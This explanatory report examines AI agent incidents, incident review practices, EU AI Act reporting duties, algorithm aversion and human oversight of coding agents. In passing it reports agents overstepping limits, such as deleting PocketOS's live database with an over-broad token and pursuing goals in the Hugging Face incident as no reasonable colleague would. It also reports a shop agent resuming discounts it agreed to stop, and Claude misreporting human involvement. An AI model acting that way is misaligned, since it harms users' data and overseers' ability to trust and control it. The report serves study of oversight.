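During the Second World War, pilots of American B-17 bombers kept raising the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the wing flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis traced what looked like pilot error to the two controls, which were next to each other and felt almost the same. Punishing the pilots would have left those controls unchanged for the next crew. Chapanis had a small wheel shape attached to the wheel control and a flap shape to the flap control, and the mistakes largely stopped.

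Software companies later adopted the idea. In 2012 John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, described "blameless" reviews, in which engineers explain what they did, what they knew and what they expected to happen, without fear of punishment. The reasoning is that people who expect punishment leave out details others need to find the cause. Allspaw still held the engineers responsible for helping to prevent a repeat.

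For more than two decades, Amazon has used a review process called Correction of Error, which it applies to incidents whether or not they affected customers. In its reply about the shopping website, Amazon also acknowledged that its systems had let the engineer's mistake do more damage than it should have. Still, if the company's public explanation begins with "user error", engineers may be less frank in the next review.

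People can also blame an agent too soon. An investigation can stop at "the model misbehaved", just as it can stop at "pilot error", before anyone asks why the model had the access that let it do so. Investigators still have to check an agent's account of what happened, even though the agent does not fear punishment.

The larger difficulty is that the evidence is often split among several companies. The PocketOS deletion involved the customer, its hosting company, the supplier of the coding tool and the supplier of the model. Each could find reasons to look for the cause elsewhere, and none had all the records. Amazon, by contrast, had made Kiro, ran Cost Explorer and employed the engineers, so it could examine the whole chain itself, which most of its customers could not do.

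### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and descended too early. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

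The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a national reporting programme the following year. Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA also waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the pilot files a report within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

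Companies that use AI agents are in much the same position as United and TWA were, because thousands of them rely on the same few models and the rest could learn from one company's near miss. A supplier can often change the agent for every customer at once, so it can act on a warning faster than an airline can retrain its pilots.

Other parts of the system would be harder to copy. A regulator's promise not to impose a penalty can reassure a pilot who worries about losing a licence, but it would do little for an employee who reports an agent failure and may worry about an employer, a confidentiality agreement or an angry client. Removing identifying details is also more difficult, because a transcript can contain many customers' names, private code and descriptions of security weaknesses, and an investigator may need some of these to find the cause of the failure.

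Reports about agents may also go out of date sooner than reports about aviation. A confusing approach to an airport stays confusing until somebody changes the chart or the instructions. A report about an agent may describe a model that its supplier has already replaced, although a badly chosen permission can stay in place through several models.

### What organisations do after an incident

Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents (the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor), with one news article for each entry. They used a language model to extract what people had done in response, and found responses in 6,902 entries. The other 2,803 articles either mentioned no response or did not describe an AI incident. The researchers then sorted 6,893 entries using 32 types of response.

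Each entry could have up to five types, so the shares below add up to more than 100%. Each range runs from the lowest share in any database to the highest.

| Response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Courts, police, regulators or lawmakers act | 34–45% |
| Someone investigates the incident | 30–43% |
| Someone reports or discloses it | 29–42% |
| The organisation restricts or withdraws the system | 20–25% |
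| Someone pays compensation or restricts sales | 13–16% |
| The organisation offers training or support | 11–17% |
| The organisation denies responsibility or avoids responding | 3–4% |

These articles report investigations and disclosures more often than restrictions on the system. Many organisations may study a problem without fixing it, but the data cannot establish that, because engineers often make fixes privately and lawsuits attract reporters. For the AI Incident Database, the researchers also used the first article linked to each incident, which may have appeared before the organisation had time to change anything.

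The figures cover all kinds of AI, not just agents. They also include announced measures, whether or not anyone carried them out. None of the 32 types is specifically a check that an earlier fix worked, although testing and monitoring could include one. The sorting seems reasonably consistent, since the model's labels matched those of each of two human annotators at least as well as the annotators' labels matched each other. The extraction was less exact. A second model compared 375 of the extracted statements with the articles and rated 87% as faithful.

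Popchanovska and colleagues treat denial separately because it can delay the information that regulators, courts and the public need. They think their figure is probably too low because companies that stay silent rarely make the news. Denial and repair can also go together. In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the country's data protection authority, but said it believed it was complying with the law.

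The taxonomy does not count a company as being in denial if it disputes technical claims but still takes corrective action. Amazon's response to the Kiro outage would probably be exempt, because the company rejected the explanation blaming AI but added safeguards anyway. The taxonomy was not designed to assess whether those safeguards address the real cause.

### Legal duties to monitor and report

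The EU's AI Act makes parts of this process a legal duty, mainly for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment, and AI safety components of some regulated products. Article 72 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing information about the system's performance throughout its life.

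Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page sets these deadlines, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident:

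- 15 days in most cases
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement of EU law

Providers can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. They must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. While investigating, they must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. If a provider can update an agent overnight, this rule could prevent a quick repair from destroying the evidence.

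Sources differ on when the reporting duty begins. The Article 73 page gives 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives dates in 2027 and 2028. The difference comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July. It postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk and the main requirements for those systems, including human oversight, but not Articles 72 and 73 themselves.

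As of December 2026, both articles formally apply, but the rules defining which systems they cover do not yet. The duties should begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, so whether an agent is covered may depend largely on whether a new model counts as such a change. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first of these dates, to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. It has already published draft guidance and a reporting form for serious incidents.

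The amendment also changes who receives some reports. A company that makes both the general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it will usually report to the EU's AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority.

Many of the failures described so far would still fall outside Article 73. An ordinary coding agent is probably not a high-risk system, so neither the Kiro outage nor the loss of PocketOS's database would likely require a report. The article also doesn't cover near misses, which make up most of what pilots can report to NASA.

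Since August 2025, makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report its summer incident, but that future incidents might not have to be reported. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

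## Why do people and organisations hesitate to hand over an outcome?

The failures described so far are good reasons to keep agents under close control. But people also turn down automated systems that outperform them, and companies that are happy with an agent's work often still want a person to approve each stage.

People's reluctance depends partly on what they would be handing over. If the manager of a letting agency tells an AI agent, "Send this reminder to these 23 tenants," the manager is delegating a step, having already chosen the tenants and the wording, and can check both beforehand. If the instruction is instead "Chase everyone who's behind on February rent," the manager is delegating an outcome, and the agent has to decide who is behind, what to write and whether to add a fee. The manager gives up those choices but still has to apologise if the agent chases a tenant who has already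 paid.

People have always delegated outcomes to employees and contractors. A builder who puts up a bad wall can lose customers, a licence or a lawsuit, so some of the responsibility passes to the builder along with the work. An AI agent has nothing of its own to lose, so whoever delegated the job usually has to answer for the result unless the supplier agrees to share the loss.

### Algorithm aversion

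The best-known experiments on this kind of reluctance are older than today's agents and concern forecasts. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five of them. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and used real application data to predict how successful past students had been compared with their classmates. The researchers had also built a statistical model from the same data.

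Before the paid part, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate their forecasts were. Another group saw the model's forecasts and the correct answers, a third saw both their own results and the model's, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

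People who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than they were. They would have earned $1.78 on average with the model and $1.38 with their own forecasts. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. The effect also appeared when people predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, a task in which their errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

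Seeing the model make mistakes lowered people's confidence in it in all four studies that tested this. Seeing a person make larger mistakes had a detectable effect on confidence in that person in only one study, where it also lowered it. Unrealistic expectations may have contributed. In one study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got about 6 right. They expected to get 17 right themselves and got about 2.

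Participants also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. That belief can be reasonable when the model is an agent. Claudius, the shop agent, agreed to stop offering discount codes but was offering them again within days. If nobody has changed an agent's instructions, memory or permissions since it made a mistake, that mistake may be a better reason for caution than a colleague's mistake would be.

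### The effect of a little control

People become much more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its answers. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict 20 school students' percentile scores on a maths test. All participants learned beforehand that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could use the model's forecasts or their own, and the researchers varied how much participants who chose the model could alter its forecasts.

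| Participants | Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| 288 people in a laboratory | None | 32% |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% |
| 816 people online | None | 47% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 71% |
| | Up to 5 percentiles on each | 71% |
| | Up to 2 percentiles on each | 68% |

People with some control also made more accurate forecasts and earned more, mainly because more of them used the model. In a third study, people used the model in different ways and then learned how well they had done. Those who had been able to adjust it were more satisfied and more likely to choose a model again.

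Adjusting a forecast by two percentiles does little to correct one that is off by 17. Participants with that two-percentile limit moved the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. They seem to have wanted some say in the result, even if it was small. An approval prompt might similarly reassure an agent's users, making them more willing to delegate without making mistakes any easier to catch. This reassurance did no harm in the experiments, because the model forecast better than the participants and the limits kept them from making its forecasts much worse. A user who approves the deletion of a database after glancing at the command has no such protection.

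### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people can also prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, and the true weight was 164. Some participants were told that the advice came from an algorithm, and the others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those earlier guesses.

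The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A value of 0 means that someone ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 for advice labelled as an algorithm's and 0.30 for the same advice labelled as people's. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore move to 152 with the algorithm label and 149 with the human label. People also relied more on advice labelled as an algorithm's when they predicted how popular songs would be and how attractive one stranger would find another. The researchers asked other academics to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and those academics expected the opposite.

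These findings are compatible with algorithm aversion because Logg and colleagues compared advice from an algorithm with advice from other people, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues mostly made people choose between an algorithm and themselves. People tend to give too little weight to anyone's advice, so preferring their own judgement does not necessarily mean that they distrust machines. The preference for algorithms weakened when Logg and colleagues had people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Many people also choose an algorithm if they haven't yet seen it make a mistake, as most of Dietvorst's participants without practice did.

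Burton, Stein and Jensen reviewed 61 articles in *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making* (2020). The causes of aversion they identified included mistaken expectations, too little control over the decision and a lack of incentives to use the algorithm. Qin, Zhou and colleagues combined 163 studies in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025) and found that people tended to prefer AI when they thought it more capable than a person and saw no need for the decision to consider individual circumstances. If either condition was missing, they tended to prefer a person. This would explain why someone might let an agent sort invoices but not decide which late-paying tenant deserves more time.

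Forecasting experiments cannot settle how people should treat agents. The participants knew exactly what they were delegating, each answer was a single number, and the worst result was a smaller bonus. Someone who delegates an outcome to an agent may not find out which actions it took, and the harm from one bad action can outweigh the benefit of many good ones.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that came closer to delegating an outcome. People reported die rolls and earned more money for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. That fell to about 75% when they had to write explicit rules for a machine that would do the reporting. Only 12–16% asked for complete honesty when they could give the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let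 them profit from a lie without spelling it out. Some people hesitate too little because handing over the choice of means makes them feel less responsible for the result.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what happened. The title refers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

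Elish's examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water, but a control panel light suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators reduced the flow of emergency water, which made the accident worse. Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot switched off. The pilots mishandled the plane, but years of reliable automation had given them little practice for that situation.

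In a more recent case, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and also criticised Uber's safety management. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Calling this a moral crumple zone draws attention to who decided that one person should watch a mostly uneventful road for hours, though the driver still bears some responsibility for neglecting the job.

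An employee who approves an agent's plan can be held responsible for it even if the agent's summary left out the dangerous part. The company receives most of the benefit when the agent works well, while the employee may lose their job when it doesn't. Refusing to delegate can therefore be sensible for the employee even if delegation would help the company. Clear rules about who answers for which failures might remove that reason to refuse, but more training in how well the agent works would not.

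The Kiro outage, which Amazon blamed on user error, is a less clear example. People control which permissions an agent receives, so it is fair to investigate a badly chosen permission. Whether the blame was fair depends on whether the engineers knew what the role allowed and had a practical way to restrict it.

### Liability

Companies also worry that they will have to pay for an agent's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot only gave information, but by the same reasoning a company is unlikely to escape liability by blaming an agent that makes a bad purchase.

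The law is less helpful to a company that wants its supplier to pay. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it compensates only individuals and excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes. A business that lost its customer database, as PocketOS did for a time, would have to rely on its contracts or on other laws. A company may therefore reasonably limit an agent until it has agreed with its supplier who pays for which losses.

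### The cost of checking

Delegating a job saves time only if

time to do it oneself > briefing + checking + chance of a missed error × cost of that error

Suppose a job takes a person an hour. Briefing the agent takes 5 minutes, the agent gets the job wrong 10% of the time, and an error that nobody catches takes ten hours to put right. Without any checking, delegation costs an average of 5 + 0.1 × 600 = 65 minutes, which is worse than doing the job by hand. A 15-minute check that leaves only 2% of jobs with an error brings this down to 32 minutes. If the same check takes 45 minutes, the total is 62 minutes and the advantage disappears, although the agent is just as good as before. (The calculation ignores mistakes that people make when they do the job themselves, which would favour the agent.)

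Coding suits agents partly because developers can run tests on the result. Other work takes much longer to check. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes an insurance agent that helps clinicians obtain approval for treatment. The agent's developers find out about some errors only through financial losses or delays for patients. Some teams in regulated fields, where little public data exists, spent months collecting and labelling examples before they could test their agents properly.

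### How companies limit agents in use

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents. Of the 306 survey responses, 86 described systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so many results cover fewer than 86 systems.

Of 60 deployed systems, 68% carried out at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% carried out fewer than five. In a question about how they evaluated their agents, 74% of 31 respondents said people checked the output. Pan and colleagues describe this as relying primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, and 52% also had a language model judge the output. Even if the researchers had chosen the systems at random, samples this small would give wide margins of error, roughly 56–79% for the ten-step limit and 57–86% for human checking.

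In 16 of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, the developers limited the agent by laying out the order of its work in advance. The insurance agent, for example, looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but cannot change the overall goal. Another team's agent investigates software failures and writes reports but cannot change the live system. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automated tests.

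Most of these teams restricted their agent because they could not yet count on it to work correctly every time, not because they distrusted AI in general. Of those who had compared their agent with other software or with people doing the work, 83% preferred the agent. Technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top priority for 38% of respondents, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Most respondents were technical staff, though, and a company's lawyers might have answered differently.

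The survey covers organisations that had already put an agent to use, so we cannot learn from it what stopped other organisations from doing so. The researchers recruited many respondents through their professional networks, and the models those respondents used are now more than a year old. Some of the limits may have loosened since, but others may last longer, because even with a better model, people would still need to find out whether an insurance decision was right.

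### Access, status and skill

Sometimes an agent cannot take over a job because it lacks the necessary access. Anthropic found that 12% of the times Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to request missing passwords, tokens or other access. Five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had to restrict what their agent did, or where they used it, because of older systems and existing security or compliance rules. From outside, these limits can look like reluctance to trust the agent. Limited access may also be a useful safeguard. PocketOS would have kept its database online if its agent had not found a token with access to the whole account.

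People may also hesitate because an agent threatens their standing. Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants were more willing to bet on a model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts rather than their own, although this compares two separate experiments. Logg and colleagues found that professionals who regularly made forecasts gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Experts also have a reputation to protect, since earlier research cited by Dietvorst and colleagues found that people judge professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person.

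Some evidence supports the worry about losing skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. Other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, an organisation that delegates a job completely may later lack people who can do it or tell whether the agent has done it well.

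### Do people give agents less autonomy than they should?

Users do hand over more as they gain experience. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

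Anthropic thinks that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the increase in interruptions does not prove that they watch more carefully. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing one, but once they turn approvals off, they have to interrupt it. Without the number of refusals, we cannot tell whether experienced users stepped in more often overall. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also have given the agent harder tasks, which need more human input.

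The trend may also reflect who kept using the product. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so even the oldest would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published its results. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default, and some people may have taken a while to change that setting.

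Anthropic went further and described a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Besides the comparison with METR's tests, it cited two trends as evidence. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Claude Code's longest turns (the top 0.1%) lengthened steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45, rather than jumping with each new model. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled between August and December, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

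The steady rise suggests a cause other than new models, possibly growing trust. Anthropic was also improving the product, and its customers may have been taking on bigger projects. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly. The staff figures are weaker evidence for an overhang, both because Claude judged which tasks had succeeded and because, if people intervened less as the agent got better, their trust was keeping up with its abilities.

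A bigger problem is deciding what it means for a model to "handle" a task. METR's five-hour estimate referred to tasks the model would complete only half the time. A user might accept those odds for a prototype that takes a minute to test, but not for a change to a payroll system. To show that people are too cautious, researchers would need to randomly assign similar tasks to agents with more or less autonomy and compare the results, including the time spent on checking and repairs.

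The claim is most convincing for software work that people can easily test and undo. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance can take significant effort, which could slow the growth of trust. The company also benefits when people use its product more. Since the study, it has released more capable models and made the automated reviewer the usual default, so both sides of the gap have changed since February.

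People's caution does not always match the difficulty of the work. On Anthropic's public interface, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The gap may exist because long tasks contain too many steps for people to approve each one, or because experienced users take on more of these tasks. Either way, a company could be too cautious about simple tasks and not cautious enough about complex ones.

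### Should an agent be the first to respond when software fails?

Many software companies keep an engineer on call to deal with failures at any hour. In August 2026, two engineers published opposing views on whether agents should take over the first response.

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argued that companies should hand on-call work to AI agents. Companies set their alarms to go off only for fairly serious signs of trouble, to avoid waking engineers needlessly. An agent could investigate thousands of small signs, dismiss the false alarms, find the causes of real failures and fix what it can. It would call an engineer only for a new kind of problem, with the evidence ready. Tane thinks most teams will refuse because they don't trust agents and because engineers have built their identities around the old way of working. He also says agents will fail without access to the logs,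 measurements and release history that an experienced engineer would use. Tane is building a company based on the idea.

A day later, Hochstein (2026) accepted in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that agents would probably fix many failures. However, Hochstein worried about complicated failures that an agent can't fix but tries to anyway. Each attempt could make things worse, and engineers might join only after several had failed. They would then have to understand both the original problem and everything the agent had changed, perhaps while the agent was still making changes. Hochstein pointed to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, in which agents pursued their goals in ways that no reasonable colleague would.

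The disagreement is partly about whether an agent can recognise when it needs help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response corrected it. These results support Hochstein's concern, but the study covered only failed runs, which excludes cases in which an agent noticed a mistake and recovered. A language model also did the classification. The study therefore shows how agents can miss their own mistakes but not how often an on-call agent would.

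Some companies have already delegated parts of this work. LeadDev reports that Facebook has for years used software that safely restarts servers and fixes hardware problems automatically. Since engineers choose the fixes beforehand, this is closer to delegating a step. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a broader arrangement, in which an agent is the first to respond when the company's system for testing and releasing code fails. Tane's proposal goes further in some respects:

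| Stage | Tane's proposal | Anthropic's team |
|---|---|---|
| Judging an alert | The agent investigates and closes false alarms. | The agent follows written criteria for when to wake an engineer. |
| Finding the cause | The agent investigates alone. | The agent investigates, and engineers can correct it or suggest other causes. |
| Fixing the problem | The agent fixes some problems automatically and proposes code changes for others. | The agent most often proposes a code change, which the on-call engineer reviews and releases. |
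| Calling for help | The agent calls an engineer when it can't find a fix. | The agent can call an engineer, and staff can also report problems themselves. |

Anthropic's on-call agent posted its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opened. Every code change still has a named human owner and needs approval. A separate agent can automatically expand or reduce the use of a new feature, a step that is easier to reverse than most repairs. Anthropic acknowledges that the on-call agent isn't always right the first time, but does not report how often it was wrong or how long incidents lasted before and after it was introduced. The system is also internal, so a mistake would mainly delay the company's own engineers.

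Tane suggests that doubtful teams start with their noisiest alert. For two weeks, an agent that can read the logs but change nothing would post its analysis before an engineer looks, and the team would count how often the engineer found something the agent had missed. This is an easy way to learn whether the agent can save people from pointless interruptions, but it would reveal little about how the agent handles serious failures. If 99 of 100 alerts are false alarms, an agent that dismisses all of them will be right 99% of the time and miss the only real problem. Because the agent can't make changes, the trial also cannot test Hochstein's scenario, in which the agent's repairs cause the damage.

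Engineers can ask whether they would react the same way to a person. A team that stops using an agent's diagnoses after one wrong answer, but forgives similar mistakes from tired colleagues, is probably showing algorithm aversion. A team that welcomes the diagnoses but won't let the agent alter a live database is making a different judgement, because a wrong repair can destroy data, whereas a wrong diagnosis wastes some time. If the team would also keep a new employee from altering the database alone, distrust of machines does not explain the rule.

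Average results can hide that difference. Suppose an agent resolves 99 of 100 incidents half an hour sooner than an engineer would have, saving about 50 hours of disruption. If its attempts to fix the hundredth make that outage 60 hours longer, the company loses time overall. If they make it only ten hours longer, refusing to use the agent leaves the company with about 40 hours of avoidable disruption. A team could keep most of the savings and avoid much of the risk by letting the agent diagnose every incident but make only repairs that an engineer can quickly reverse.

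## What do human supervisors do in practice, and why does step-by-step approval fail?

Most people who supervise agents have had to work out how on their own. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers about how they supervise agents, for about an hour each, in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day, and thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience.

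The sample is narrow. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, partly because developers elsewhere were wary of discussing confidential projects. Most worked at well-funded firms and gave their agents fairly small tasks. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what kinds of supervision exist than of how common each kind is. The researchers asked what people did before, during and after a run, which partly explains why the answers fall into stages.

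### Four kinds of oversight work

Some developers set limits beforehand, using a file of standing instructions about the project or a list of things the agent must never delete. Others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over the agent, and one could not choose the model because another team had set it up.

Developers planned with the agent by having it draft a plan, which they then questioned and changed. They also split large jobs into pieces that they could test separately. One developer had learned to do this after an agent left to work alone made an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, a conflicting one in another. When a plan kept missing the point, another developer wrote the crucial lines of code by hand and gave them to the agent.

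Developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. Most never set out to read its reasoning, and those who looked mostly skimmed. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as a run that took unusually long. Correcting an agent midway often failed, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that small tasks made watching seem unnecessary, since the agent soon finished and the developer could check the result.

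Developers talked most about reviewing an agent's work afterwards. One read every line of code meant for a shared system, because colleagues would expect the developer to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration that nobody would build on. An agent asked to fix one fault might also change something else, so the developer had to read everything again.

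Supervisors appear more active in a later study. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions and oversight, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. But people can interrupt an agent after one glance at the screen, without following the whole run. Respondents could also choose several answers, and 40% said they let agents run with little monitoring.

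### How well the review shortcuts work

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers used four shortcuts to get through their reviews:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, explanations and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

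The researchers see these shortcuts as necessary because nobody has time to do the whole job, not as laziness. Still, the last shortcut removes the check where the person most needs one. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that all of them "looked legit".

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) report an experiment directly relevant to the second shortcut. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the tests that came with the task. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence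 in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Python beginners resolved 17% of the defects and advanced Python programmers 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with agents made no detectable difference.

In two other tasks, the tests failed and a comment pointed out the problem. This seems to have made people more careful, but not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. The numbers are small. Some tasks were also much harder than others, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

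Clearer information about an agent's work does not necessarily lead to better judgements. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, participants and the agent miscalculated a family's savings from annual aquarium passes in 10 of 12 attempts. A participant who was ordering food read in the log that the agent had put three items in the basket and believed it, although the basket contained only two.

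The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve participants are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a reason to measure how many errors a new display helps people catch, not just whether they like it.

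### What people do with approval prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of approval prompts. When Claude presents a plan, they reject 39%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and about half of the active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. (Anthropic's earlier study had found that people approve more automatically as they gain experience.)

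The 97% approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a supervisor who refused every dangerous action and nothing else would approve 99.9%. Users can also reject plans, like prompts, for reasons other than safety, but the rejected plans do show that the same users often say no when the agent asks about the whole job in language they can follow.

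Survey responses suggest that people pay little attention to many permission prompts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 agent users said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. People may overstate how careful they are, so the true share who read prompts carefully could be lower.

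A sensible person might stop reading approval prompts because dangerous ones are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, and a developer answers 100 prompts a day, taking ten seconds to read each one properly. The developer would read for about 17 minutes a day and meet a dangerous command about once every 100 working days, after roughly 28 hours of reading. That may be worth it if the command would delete a company's database, but on most days the reading would only delay the developer's work.

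Reading approval prompts carefully may not be enough either, because they usually show a command and not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly found that prompts for single commands, the most common kind in current products, give users the least information.

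The PocketOS deletion would have been hard to judge from an approval prompt, because the storage volume's name did not indicate that it held live data.

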